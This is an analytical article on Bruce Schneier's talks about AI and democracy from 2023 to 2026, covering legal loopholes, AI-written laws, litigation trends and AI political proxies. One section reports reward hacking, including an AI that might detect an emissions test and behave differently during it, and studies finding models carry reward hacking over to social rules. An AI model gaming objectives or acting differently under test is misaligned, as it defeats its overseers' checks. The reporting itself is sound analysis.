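# Bruce Schneier's talks on AI and democracy, 2023 to 2026

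## The 2023 RSA keynote: democracy as a system that can be hacked

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security writer who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School. He has written a monthly security newsletter since 1998 and a blog since 2004, and he sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Since 2023 he has given a series of talks on how artificial intelligence will affect democracy. The talks share the premise that a political system is a set of rules, that people look for flaws in those rules much as they do in software, and that lawmakers may be able to learn from software security experts. Much of this material went into *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), which he wrote with the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders.

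The earliest of the talks was a keynote on 25 April 2023 at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, the computer-security industry's large annual gathering. The conference has many keynotes; the hosts of the podcast Chaos Lever counted 36 in 2024, when some 42,000 people attended. Democracy is an odd subject for that audience, and in an interview soon afterwards, CyberScoop's *Bruce Schneier gets inside the hacker's mind*, Schneier called his talk "the most un-RSA talk ever given at RSA". The programme listed it as "Cybersecurity Thinking to Reinvent Democracy", but the published transcript is titled "Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI". Schneier explained in the interview that speakers must submit titles months ahead, before he knows what he will say.

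### What Schneier means by a hack

Schneier took the talk's vocabulary from *A Hacker's Mind*, a book he had published that February. In *New Book*, his announcement of the title, he extended "hacking" from its usual meaning of breaking into computers to subverting any system's rules in ways nobody intended. A hacker in this sense follows the rules but defeats their purpose, whereas someone who copies a neighbour's exam answers breaks a rule and is only cheating.

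Computing terms also apply to the tax code. A bug is a mistake in a program. Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) defines a vulnerability as a bug that an attacker can trigger on purpose to gain some advantage. An exploit is the method of doing so. His example was the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which attackers entered through a flaw in the software behind a complaints website, moved on to the rest of the network, and stole personal data on 147 million people. A tax code, like a program, is a set of instructions. It takes facts about a person's income and returns a sum owed. Its vulnerabilities are loopholes, its exploits are tax-avoidance strategies, and its malicious ("black hat") hackers are tax attorneys.

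The keynote's main example is the Roth individual retirement account (Roth IRA) of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. A Roth IRA is an American savings account whose investment gains the government never taxes. Congress created it in 1997 for middle-class savers and restricted who could contribute and how much. In 1999 people could contribute at most $2,000 a year, but there is no limit on how much the investments can grow.

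Financial Advisor magazine reported that Thiel put 1.7 million shares of PayPal, then a private company, in his account that year at a tenth of a cent each. The shares cost about $1,700 in total, which was under the limit. Within a year the account grew from $1,664 to $3.8 million. Thiel later used it to invest in Facebook and Palantir, and by 2019 it held $5 billion. The average Roth account held about $39,000 in 2018, according to ProPublica, the investigative newsroom that broke the story. Few savers could copy the method, because it depends on buying shares that the public cannot buy, at a price that was not set on an open market.

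Thiel's share purchase is a less clear example of a hack than Schneier suggests. Tax lawyers told ProPublica that it risked breaking the tax authority's rules, and the reporters could not establish whether the government had ever challenged it. If the shares were worth more than a tenth of a cent each, Thiel may have put in more than the law allowed, which would be cheating by Schneier's own definition. Running a software exploit usually shows quickly whether the system allows it, but nobody knows for certain what a law permits until an official or a judge decides, and that may never happen.

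### Three problems, each feeding the next

In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, Schneier (2023) describes every form of government as an information system. It turns individual beliefs and preferences into a group decision, which the group then corrects using feedback on how well it is working. A monarchy takes in one person's preferences, while an ideal democracy takes in everyone's, through channels such as elections, opinion polls, lobbying, protests and public comments on draft regulations. In his account, autocracies do badly because they neither draw on what their populations know nor reliably hear from them when a policy fails.

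On this definition, existing institutions look like engineering choices made under old constraints. In the mid-eighteenth century, travel and communication were hard, so each district sent one person to the capital to pass laws in its name. Schneier calls the result the best form of government possible with the technology of the time, and a coarse approximation of what people wanted. James Madison argued in 1787 that representatives would filter out extreme opinions and that distance would keep extremists from organising. Schneier says social media breaks both protections. He therefore treats misinformation as a symptom of a system that rewards people for spreading it, and he wants to change that reward.

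This leads to Schneier's first problem, misaligned incentives. What is best for a small group is often bad for the whole. Democracies and markets use this misalignment by letting parties and firms compete, on the theory that competition will produce good decisions overall. This is expensive. Schneier cites $14.5 billion for the 2020 American elections and $780 billion a year for advertising worldwide. People accepted such costs because central planning seemed worse, but he thinks that judgement may be out of date now that coordination is easier. He points to Walmart and Amazon as evidence that large, centrally planned units can compete. He adds that, comparing market value with gross domestic product (GDP), Apple would be the eighth largest country and Microsoft the tenth.

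That ranking compares a stock with a flow. Market value is the price, on one day, of a claim to all of a company's future profits, whereas GDP is what a country produces in a year. Apple's annual sales would be a fairer figure. In its 2022 financial year they were about $394 billion, close to Denmark's GDP, but even this overstates Apple's relative size, because sales include the cost of parts made by other firms and GDP counts only the value added. Large companies do plan internally, so the point is partly right. But Walmart plans inside a market, where it can use prices to plan and will lose customers to rivals if it plans badly. Schneier does not say what would take the place of those prices and rivals for a government.

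The second problem is hacking, and misaligned incentives give people a motive for it. When one side's gain is the other's loss, looking for loopholes is a sound strategy, though a parasitic one. Loopholes exist because rules are always incomplete, inconsistent or outdated somewhere. Schneier's examples include gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party), the filibuster (blocking a bill by refusing to end debate on it) and adding unrelated provisions to bills that have to pass. Software companies normally patch the flaws they learn about, but he argues that in politics the rich use their power to prevent anyone from fixing the flaws they benefit from.

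The analogy with software is somewhat weaker here. Programmers can usually say what they meant a program to do, but a constitution has many authors who wanted different things, and the legislators who draw a gerrymandered map intend exactly the result they get. Calling the map a hack therefore requires a prior view about what districts are for. Schneier knows that such views follow party lines. He told CyberScoop that people whose own party has gerrymandered itself into power "kind of like it". In the keynote he still calls the blocking of democratic progress a hack in itself, using the word to express little more than disapproval.

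The third problem is that governments are unsuited to the power people now have. Most laws let people act freely and address harm after it occurs, which was tolerable while one person could do only limited damage. Societies require permission first for more dangerous activities. Drivers need licences, pilots must meet much stricter requirements, and drug companies face rules at every stage from research to sale. Schneier expects synthetic biology and AI to give a large share of jobs at least as much potential for damage as a pilot's, and he doubts that requiring permission will be enough then.

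He connects the three problems. Incentives that favour local gain encourage hacking, and powerful technology, including AI, multiplies the harm that each hack can do. He predicts that AI will "supercharge" hacking because separately written rules interact in more ways than people can follow. An AI, he argues, could search those interactions for new tax loopholes, ways around financial regulation, or openings for "micro-legislation", tiny changes in a law that quietly benefit someone. He developed the idea of micro-legislation the following year.

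Schneier's argument is weakest where it connects hacking to catastrophe. Thiel's account cost the Treasury money but put no one in danger, while someone who released an engineered pathogen would endanger everybody without needing a loophole. Schneier does mention intermediate cases, such as opioids and climate change, where he thinks hacking has overwhelmed the safeguards, but he lists them in a single sentence without developing any of them.

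### Remedies he floated, and the limits he set

Schneier wants institutions that align individual and group interests, resist hacking and react quickly. He wants some to be larger than the nation state and others smaller, because few problems are still "the size of France or Virginia". He points out that friends choosing a restaurant, one of them kosher and another vegetarian, would never use a winner-take-all ballot. Countries use such ballots because nothing better would scale in the eighteenth century, and he hopes technology can now make other methods scale.

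As an example of quick reaction, Schneier imagines a court telling Thiel that this is not how Roth accounts are supposed to work and ordering him to pay the tax. The appeal is obvious, but a court that can do this to Thiel can do it to anyone who relied on the written rule. Near the end, Schneier grants that agility raises questions about authority and that people can hack it too.

He then mentions two designs but says he advocates neither. Sortition means choosing citizens by lot to study an issue and reach a decision. Ancient Greek and Renaissance Italian cities used it, European governments have begun to use it again, and in the United States it remains only in the jury system. In a liquid democracy, every citizen has a vote and may give it to anyone as a proxy, so a representative with 40,000 proxies casts a vote worth 40,000. Company shareholders do something similar. Both designs would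 address the cause of the first problem, since members of an assembly chosen by lot have no campaigns to finance, and voters who can give their proxy to anyone aren't limited to a short list of local candidates. He says neither design is immune to hacking, though designers could build in security from the start.

The third idea is an AI that votes for its owner "thousands of times a day". Schneier describes two versions but spends little time on the difference. One would infer its owner's preferences and vote on them. The other would vote on the preferences it infers its owner would have after reading up on the issue and escaping misinformation. This second version could vote against what its owner thinks, and whoever built it would have decided what counts as being well informed. In 2023 Schneier drops the idea almost as soon as he raises it, remarking that the talk is "rapidly devolving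 into technological solutionism", but his later talks return to personal AI representatives.

Schneier then raises objections, which are the best part of the keynote. He is comfortable with an algorithm running a thermostat, driving a car or timing traffic lights, but less sure about one that sets tax rates, or one that recommends declaring war and cannot explain why. He wants any AI that acts for him to be under his control, not a corporation's. He also worries about learned helplessness, where people lose a skill once a machine exercises it for them. He thinks it would be harmful to forget how to run a democracy, though probably not to forget how to drive.

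His deepest objection concerns what political theorists call preference formation. People form their policy preferences by learning, arguing, bargaining and adapting, so an AI that looked for its owner's preference on an issue the owner had never discussed might find none to represent. Schneier sees a more modest role for AI in moderating discussions and pointing out where people agree and differ.

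This is hard to reconcile with his opening definition. A process for turning preferences into decisions needs the preferences to exist before it starts. If democracy creates those preferences, a more accurate or efficient way of collecting them may spoil them. Schneier keeps both ideas and says that deliberation and competition "fuel the information system". The political scientist Virginia Eubanks later objected to the premise that democracy is an information system.

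Midway through the talk, Schneier asks why there cannot be "a game where everybody wins". Towards the end he answers that such a game is impossible, because people want different ways of life and an "optimal" policy is always optimal for someone, in some respect, over some period. He instead borrows a distinction from video games, between those in which players fight one another and those in which they face a hostile environment together, and proposes moving politics towards the second kind. He does not say how far it could move, given that disagreement is permanent.

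Schneier also doesn't say how to begin the transition, and admits he hasn't given it "a moment's thought". He adds that incentives, hacking and power would affect it too. The omission matters more than he suggests, because if the powerful can stop a patch to the Roth account, they can presumably stop a new constitution. In the CyberScoop interview, he defends the exercise by arguing that partisans reason better about institutions when they start from a clean slate and cannot tell who will win. John Rawls gave a similar reason for his "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Schneier's argument is a fair reason to hold the discussion, but it doesn't show how to overcome opposition from the powerful.

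### How the trade press reported the keynote

Nearly all the coverage came from technology and security publications, and it was friendly. SiliconANGLE's *Bruce Schneier's plan to reinvent democracy* (2023) includes its writer's admission to being "a complete Bruce Schneier fanboy", but it is also the article that reported dissent. Several people at the conference objected that any working democracy needs a common base of facts, which misinformation destroys. They had a point, because a feedback loop needs citizens who can agree on whether a policy worked. Schneier's account explains why people spread falsehoods, but better incentives would not immediately restore that agreement.

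The same writer asked him about "Franchise", a 1955 Isaac Asimov story in which a computer picks one citizen and settles an election by questioning that person. Schneier said he did not think it was a serious proposal, but he took seriously the idea that polling might be more accurate than voting. He reasoned that elections have errors at every step, so a very close result is a statistical tie, which the law has no way to declare.

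The reports departed from the text of the keynote in their coverage of AI. Schneier's subject was institutions, and he gave AI a few paragraphs of prediction, a few of speculation and then a warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC: AI Can Help Save Our Democracy* (2023) has by far the most hopeful headline. The article itself is more careful, and notes that he had no specific proposals and insisted on keeping humans at the core. But it misreads the passage on Walmart and Amazon as a complaint that corporations now compete with governments, when he cited them as evidence that planning can work.

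The headline of SC Media's *How AI subverts democracy and how to fight back* (2023) is misleading in the other direction, because it presents AI as the culprit. The text then presents AI as both "the problem and the solution" and conflates two of Schneier's ideas, describing liquid democracy as a system in which an AI tracks each person's preferences and votes on them. In the transcript, liquid democracy involves only people and their proxies. Schneier brings up the voting AI later and backs away from it. A reader who had only this report would think he recommended what he warned against. SiliconANGLE quoted his wish for a game that everyone wins but left out his conclusion that no such game exists.

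### The prediction about AI hackers, three years on

Schneier had already given a talk on how AI would find loopholes before his 2023 keynote, at the 2021 RSA Conference. In February 2023, he warned in Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023) that software companies can fix a flaw quickly, while human institutions change far more slowly. At the time of the keynote, he still called much of the AI material science fiction, though "not far-off science fiction".

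He returned to the prediction on 7 August 2026 in "Hacking AI", a talk at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In the essay he based on the talk, *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted, and concedes that the definition is subjective. He distinguishes between two dangers. A person might give an AI the world's tax codes and ask for profitable loopholes, or an AI pursuing some innocent goal might exploit a loophole without being asked. The second worries him more because people might never find out.

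An AI can find hacks through what researchers call reward hacking, in which it achieves the goal it was given in a way its designers did not want. In one simulation, an AI that was supposed to reach a distant finish line made itself very tall and fell across it. A robot vacuum cleaner that a researcher was training not to bump into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier compares these examples to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently during it. An AI told to maximise engine performance and pass the test might find the same trick, and its owners would know only that the engine performed well.

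The prediction has proved correct for software. Schneier (2026) reported in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla had used Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. By August he was saying that AIs find and exploit flaws in code largely on their own. The Mozilla case also gives some support to his 2023 guess to CyberScoop that AI would help defenders more than attackers in the near term, although it covers only one browser, and Mozilla's capable security team makes it a favourable case.

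In the abstract that Schneier posted with the video of his DEF CON talk, AIs are already exploiting computer code and will "soon" do the same to other kinds of code, such as tax codes and other laws. The research so far fits that wording. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on American tax law. They asked the models to check known avoidance strategies, complete partial ones and devise new ones. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), from the same month, was more sceptical. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. The paper's main legal example is the Australian crisis of 2017, when several members of parliament lost their seats because of a neglected constitutional bar on dual citizens. It concluded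 that the models of the day might not reliably find flaws of that importance.

Those results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Two newer works go further. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observe that a regulation resembles a reward function because it sets thresholds and exceptions and leaves much of its purpose unstated. They built 72 simulated social settings to test whether models trained by trial and reward extend their reward hacking to such rules, and they report that the models do. This is the closest to a test of Schneier's second danger, though it took place in simulation.

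In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to look for exploits in law that is in force. The German constitution requires every government regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorises it, and any part that the cited provision does not cover is void. One of their findings concerns a July 2026 amendment to the rules on occupational diseases, which makes the working papers of an expert council confidential. The power to regulate the council comes from subsection 1a of the relevant statute, but the amendment cites only subsection 1. The confidentiality rule may therefore be void, and someone who wanted the papers could try to obtain them on that ground.

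This is a flaw in an actual law, and Ringe and Folkerts believe that nobody had recorded it before. It would work as an exploit only if a judge agreed with them, and they point out that courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation. They published only flaws whose exploitation they thought would do no serious harm, so their examples reveal little about how bad the worst ones are. In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) described such work as "still in its early stages, but definitely something that's coming".

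Slow feedback is another reason for the lag, besides the difficulty of law. A model searching for software flaws can run an exploit to see immediately whether it works, and can repeat this thousands of times. A model searching for tax loopholes can't test its ideas this way, and a person who uses one may wait years for an audit. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Schneier wrote in his November newsletter that legislatures also move far too slowly to fix loopholes the way software companies patch code.

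Ringe and Folkerts suggest that lawmakers use advanced AI to harden legislation, and in the 2023 keynote Schneier had proposed using AI to find tax loopholes before they become law. A ministry running such a check would probably catch a missing citation and would have no motive to leave it in. Loopholes that benefit wealthy people are harder to close. ProPublica had published the details of Thiel's account almost two years before Schneier cited it in San Francisco as a flaw that nobody had fixed.

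## The 2024 RSA keynote: five areas of democracy that AI will change

Schneier spent only a few paragraphs of his 2023 keynote on AI. When he returned to the RSA Conference on 7 May 2024, his whole talk, "AI and Democracy", was about it. He published the text that month as *How AI Will Change Democracy*, first in CyberScoop and then on his blog. The talk surveys likely uses of AI and proposes no new institutions. Two and a half years later, some of its dozens of predictions can be compared with events.

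### From a change of degree to a change of kind

Schneier expects AI mostly to do things that people already do competently. He is interested in how a task changes in speed, scale, scope or sophistication when a machine takes it over. AI stock traders matter because they are fast, not because they trade better than people. Go programs win with more sophisticated strategies, some of them entirely new. AI-controlled social media accounts worry people because one operator could run millions. A large enough change of degree becomes a change of kind, as high-speed trading has become a different activity from ordinary trading. He gives no example of scope here, but near the end of the talk he uses the word to describe law enforcement that nobody can evade.

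He says AI can summarise, explain, persuade, predict, assess and decide. He describes a decision as a prediction plus an assessment. He then looks at where democracy uses these abilities. He again treats democracy as a way of turning individual preferences into group decisions, but this time he includes the decisions of bureaucrats.

The method is useful because it directs attention to the system around a task. But Schneier never says how large a change of degree has to be before it becomes a change of kind. If lawsuits doubled, courts might only need more staff, but a hundredfold increase would end litigation as people know it. A prediction of more lawsuits is therefore not very useful without an estimate of how many more.

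### Politicians

Schneier mentions propaganda only briefly and asks how persuasion by AI might go well. Candidates used to reach voters through books and speeches, but a candidate's chatbot could discuss any issue with each voter individually. AI could also raise funds, coordinate campaign workers and supplement polls by answering questions as different voters might. Campaign staff already do most of this, so AI would mainly increase the scale. He also expects politicians to seem more like AI. The public already knows that presidents don't write their speeches and that an autopen signs their holiday cards, and he thinks people will accept AI-written messages as easily.

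Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer and science-fiction writer, put Schneier's chatbot idea into practice within two months of the keynote. He ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024 with an AI avatar that answered about 8,600 questions from voters in 17 days. He came fifth of 56 candidates, and a year later he won a seat in the upper house of the national parliament. It is hard to tell how many votes the avatar's answers won him, because using an avatar also brought him press coverage.

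In the United States, the most visible use has been advertising. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that, by one count, campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that month's midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. Schneier had said that nobody knew whether the tools would favour one ideology. The figures don't settle that, because they don't measure whether the ads worked.

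These ads resemble television commercials more than the chatbots Schneier described, since they send one message to many people and viewers can't converse with them. Some were deepfakes, which he had chosen not to discuss. He gave a version of the talk at TEDxBillings in Montana in the summer of 2024, and his abstract for the recording, *AI and the Future of Democracy* (2024), called misinformation and deepfakes "too small and obvious". Two years later, American campaigns' visible spending on AI went to these obvious uses.

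### Legislators and officials

Schneier says a law is "just a piece of generated text that a government agrees to ...". His example comes from Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, where councilman Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. His prompt was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), and ChatGPT wrote the law in 15 seconds, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. Rosário gave the text to his 35 colleagues unchanged, without telling them that ChatGPT had written it. They passed it unanimously in October 2023, and it came into force on 23 November.

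Rosário then revealed what he had done. He told the Associated Press, in a story The Independent carried, that the council would never have voted on the proposal if he had revealed it earlier. Schneier calls Porto Alegre the first city to enact a law written entirely by AI. The Associated Press said only that the law appeared to be the first of its kind in Brazil.

The case is weak evidence of how well AI can draft a difficult law. Rosário picked a subject that To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers* calls "purposefully boring", because he expected it to pass easily. His prompt already contained the basic policy, but he told the Washington Post that ChatGPT added a clause he had not asked for. If a stolen meter was not replaced within 30 days, the owner would owe nothing for water. The council unanimously approved the law with this clause included.

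That clause was harmless, but someone could slip a harmful one into a bill in the same way. Such micro-legislation may be only a word or a punctuation mark, and Schneier expects AI to be good at inserting it into large bills. He also expects AI to help legislators see the unintended consequences of a change by simulating how the change would interact with other laws and with people's behaviour.

Schneier's larger prediction is that AI could shift power from the executive to the legislature. American statutes tend to be general, and government agencies work out the details. If AI could write those details, legislators could vote on them directly. He thinks this would matter most when different parties control the two branches. In June 2024, weeks after the talk, the Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to be specific by ruling that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear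 statute.

However, laws are also vague for reasons other than a shortage of drafters, and AI removes none of them. Vague wording lets opponents agree on a bill, allows an agency to adapt when facts change, and leaves the agency to take the blame for unpopular details. A longer statute would also give lobbyists more places to hide micro-legislation, and legislators who barely read short bills would be unlikely to read a thousand pages of technical standards.

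Agencies can use AI as well, and the clearest signs that AI drafting has spread since 2024 come from executive branches. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws, and in January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Schneier was right that governments would draft with AI, but there is little sign yet that legislatures will gain power from it.

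In Schneier's account, AI would change bureaucracy more generally by doing work that agencies lack the staff for, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits or auditing every contract. One of his examples is a trade negotiation. Human negotiators concentrate on a few issues because they cannot keep more in mind, while two AIs could bargain over thousands of variables at once and might recommend a strategy that no official understands. Schneier suggests that governments might be more willing to follow such advice once they had a record of its accuracy. That record would be slow to build, because a country signs few trade agreements and never learns what a different agreement would have achieved.

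### What happens when suing is cheap

For the legal system, Schneier imagines cameras in every slaughterhouse to detect animal-welfare violations, and an AI arbitrator that could give business partners a ruling within minutes, several times a day if they like. Researchers have since come closest to testing another of his examples, the cost of a lawsuit.

Suing is expensive, so most people with trivial complaints don't do it, and a lawsuit therefore shows the other side that the person suing is serious. If AI prepares the case for free, people with trivial complaints can sue as readily as people with major ones, and a lawsuit no longer shows that someone is serious. Schneier predicts "orders of magnitude more lawsuits", which would overwhelm the courts.

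But cost was always a poor filter, because it also stops people with strong claims but no money. Schneier sees cheap legal help as a benefit to them, and he thinks an AI public defender would be much better than a bad, overworked human one. But if a lawyer with AI does better than AI alone, the rich will have an advantage over poor people who can afford only the AI. The best lawyers already use AI. According to Lawfare, Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, prepared for a Supreme Court argument with an AI system that predicted one justice's question "almost verbatim".

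The American federal courts are a good place to look for the flood, because the share of civil cases in which someone appears without a lawyer had been steady for about two decades. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases and found that this share rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before ChatGPT to 41,490.

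The pattern is what one would expect if AI had caused the increase, though Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that it did. Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The growth came almost entirely from plaintiffs, who choose to be in court, rather than from defendants. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and was essentially absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on samples of complaints, including those by lawyers. It flagged one of 800 from 2019 to 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026.

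The courts' workload has grown faster than the number of cases. In mid-2025, a self-represented case had 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and the like) in its first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before ChatGPT. Docket entries also rose in cases with lawyers. Because there were also more self-represented cases, their total entries per court rose by 158%, but cases took no longer to resolve.

Lawsuits have therefore increased, as Schneier predicted, but so far by less than he expected. Self-represented cases have not quite doubled, and Shah and Levy put the growth in all civil filings at about 14%. Part of the explanation is that a federal plaintiff still has to pay a $405 filing fee, spend time on the case and risk losing. State courts, which handle most American litigation, are usually cheaper and simpler, so the effect there may be larger. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits,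 Especially for People Without Lawyers* reported in November 2026 that Stanford researchers had found signs of AI writing in over a third of civil suits filed that year in two California counties, excluding debt collection. The finding doesn't show how many extra suits people filed because of AI.

It is less clear whether the newcomers gain anything. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. The AI-flagged complaints contained more legal citations, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to justice. The surge also doesn't seem to come mainly from the poor, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Still, a plaintiff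 whose case is dismissed has had a hearing of some kind, and if the success rate holds while filings rise, more people win.

Shah and Levy, by contrast, found that outcomes for self-represented litigants as a whole had barely changed. The two findings are compatible because Cohen-Sasson attributes about 14% of the freely written complaints to AI, and a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in that group would raise the overall rate by only about one point. AI's true effect could be larger or smaller, because the flag relies on style and must miss some AI-written complaints.

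Nobody has directly tested whether a lawsuit would stop being a signal. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23% of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, whereas one might expect a fall if defendants had stopped taking suits seriously. But defendants may be settling to avoid the expense of answering so many filings.

Some judges have begun to limit the time they give to AI filings. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). The following month a Florida appeal court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing documents on his own behalf. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that many of the documents were AI-generated. Cost used to limit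 what people filed, whereas such orders limit it according to a litigant's conduct. That is fairer, but someone has to read the filings before a court can judge that conduct.

### Citizens and the "lossy bottleneck"

AI could explain political issues to citizens, report on council meetings that no journalist attends, and help people claim benefits. Schneier warns that not everyone will welcome the help with benefits, because governments sometimes make procedures difficult on purpose. He then suggests that AI could eliminate the need for politicians.

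Schneier says countries have representatives because most people pay little attention to politics and the debating chamber couldn't hold them all. But representation loses information. A voter with yes-or-no views on twenty issues holds one of about a million possible combinations, while a ballot with two names records only one of two choices. Others have called this democracy's "lossy bottleneck", after file formats that save space by discarding detail. Schneier imagines a personal AI that learns its owner's politics and debates policy with millions of other such AIs until they reach a consensus. He thinks that, sooner than that, AI advice on how to vote could let a ballot carry five or six hundred initiatives instead of five or six.

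Schneier had backed away from the idea of a voting AI in 2023. In the 2024 keynote, he calls it "further out there" but pursues it. He later wrote an essay on it, *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), and gave it a chapter in *Rewiring Democracy*.

Recording preferences more fully doesn't settle how to combine them. Suppose a third of voters rank three budgets A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Even if the AIs knew these rankings perfectly, no budget would beat both of the others by majority vote. Someone has to choose a rule for such cases, and whoever chooses it has power over the result. Schneier's phrase "coming to a consensus" doesn't address this problem.

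He has since qualified the idea. In an interview he summarised on his blog as *The Godfather of Security, Bruce Schneier, Rewires Democracy*, he argued that government by AI would be dystopian even if every decision were perfect, because democracy is the process of deciding. On that view, an AI representative could advise its owner but should not replace the owner's judgement.

### The security conditions

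Towards the end, Schneier turns to security, his audience's profession. He says all these uses of AI need some mix of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard goals of computer security, and that the right mix depends on the details of each use.

The first detail is incentives. Some users want an AI to be accurate, while others want to subvert it, for instance by hiding instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). The AI's owner usually isn't its user, and Schneier expects surveillance and advertising to become the owner's business model. Some errors do more harm than others. A candidate can easily correct a chatbot that invents a silly policy, but a mistake on immigration papers can get someone deported. AI also makes different kinds of mistakes than people do, so comparing error rates is not enough, and a democratic system must be able to correct the AI's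 mistakes.

Many uses of AI have adversaries. Two countries that negotiate through AIs, for example, will try to hack each other's systems, attacking both the models and the ordinary computers they run on. Secrecy is also a problem, because language models work best with access to everything, while intelligence agencies protect secrets by dividing them up. Schneier says AI increases its users' power, but some users gain more than others. He also says that whether to trust AI depends more on the application than on the AI itself, and that democratic uses will probably need more transparency than corporate ones, as well as models that no technology monopoly owns.

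He lists these conditions but doesn't apply them to his five areas. AI representatives would probably meet them least well. Bribing a legislator gains one vote, but if millions of AI representatives ran on one company's model, altering that model could shift millions of votes slightly. Citizens who had stopped following politics because their AI did it for them would be unlikely to notice.

### How people received the talk

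InformationWeek published Snider's *Bruce Schneier* (2024) the next day. It summarizes the talk neutrally and reports no audience reaction. It leaves out the flood of lawsuits, the AI representatives and all of the security conditions, the last of which is a surprising omission in a report from a security conference. It also says that humans will need to make the final decision in negotiations, but Schneier only asked whether they would follow the AI blindly.

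The text of the talk on Schneier's blog drew 43 comments, though much of the thread is about prisons and water rights. The comments about the talk are mostly sceptical, but they come from people who chose to write, some of them repeatedly. One reader found the tone "far too chirpy". Schneier had said at the start that he would be optimistic about the technology and less so about its social effects. The complaint doesn't fit his worries about deportation and the power of the rich, but it is a fairer criticism of the section on politicians.

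Another commenter, Tim Van Beek, objected that people discuss what AI clearly cannot do and neglect what it can. This is a fair criticism of the writing. Schneier warns that much of the talk is science fiction, but he then puts "AIs can be lawyers" and "AIs can also write laws" both in the present tense, when only the second had happened. But Van Beek's view of what was worth discussing has aged badly. In a radio interview about *Rewiring Democracy* on Truth Network, Schneier said that things he and Sanders wrote about as the future kept happening, so they had to move them into the past.

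Van Beek also argued that chatbots of the current design would never be able to cite their sources, because the model doesn't store where its information came from. He was right that the model doesn't store this, but a chatbot can still cite sources by searching for documents while it answers and linking to them. Schneier, however, was too generous in claiming that chatbots could already cite properly. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the law professor Harry Surden counted at least 1,000 incidents in which lawyers filed briefs with fabricated citations in federal courts. That September, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* described a judge removing a lawyer from a case over "inaccurate and fictitious" citations.

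Schneier imagined a law to show how AI might make legislation incomprehensible. Engineers would train an AI on street-camera footage until it recognised dangerous driving better than people do, and legislators would then define reckless driving as whatever that AI flagged. The best objection came from a commenter called JPA, who had once assessed defendants' states of mind in Oregon. JPA replied that reckless driving there requires an intent to disregard safety, and that without that intent the charge is careless driving. Camera footage shows how a car moves but not what the driver intended, so Schneier's law would replace the existing offence with one that ignores the driver's state of mind.

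## The trust lectures: why AI is a service and not a friend

Most of the uses of AI in the 2024 keynote require people to trust it. Schneier had already lectured on what that trust means at a Harvard Kennedy School lunch seminar on 20 September 2023. In its event notice, *AI Cyber Lunch*, the Belfer Center listed the talk as "How AI Breaks Trust" and prohibited recording. There seems to be no public record of the questions that followed. Schneier published the text in November 2023 as "AI and Trust" and gave a revised version, "AI, Security, and Trust", as a keynote at the RSA Conference on 29 April 2025.

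Schneier makes the same argument in both lectures, often word for word. He says people use one word for two kinds of trust, and machines that converse will lead them to confuse the two more often. He argues that the companies that own the machines will profit from the confusion, and that only government can prevent this. In 2025 he added some doubt about whether governments can do so, along with a long passage on the security of AI systems. He dropped a proposal that whoever holds people's data should owe them the kind of loyalty a doctor owes a patient.

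### Interpersonal and social trust

In *AI and Trust*, Schneier calls the trust that people place in a friend interpersonal trust. It rests more on the friend's character and intentions than on any particular action. Social trust lets people rely on strangers, and it requires only that those strangers behave predictably, whatever their motives. Someone who wants a package taken across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Either will deliver it, but only the paid service can grow to the size of FedEx.

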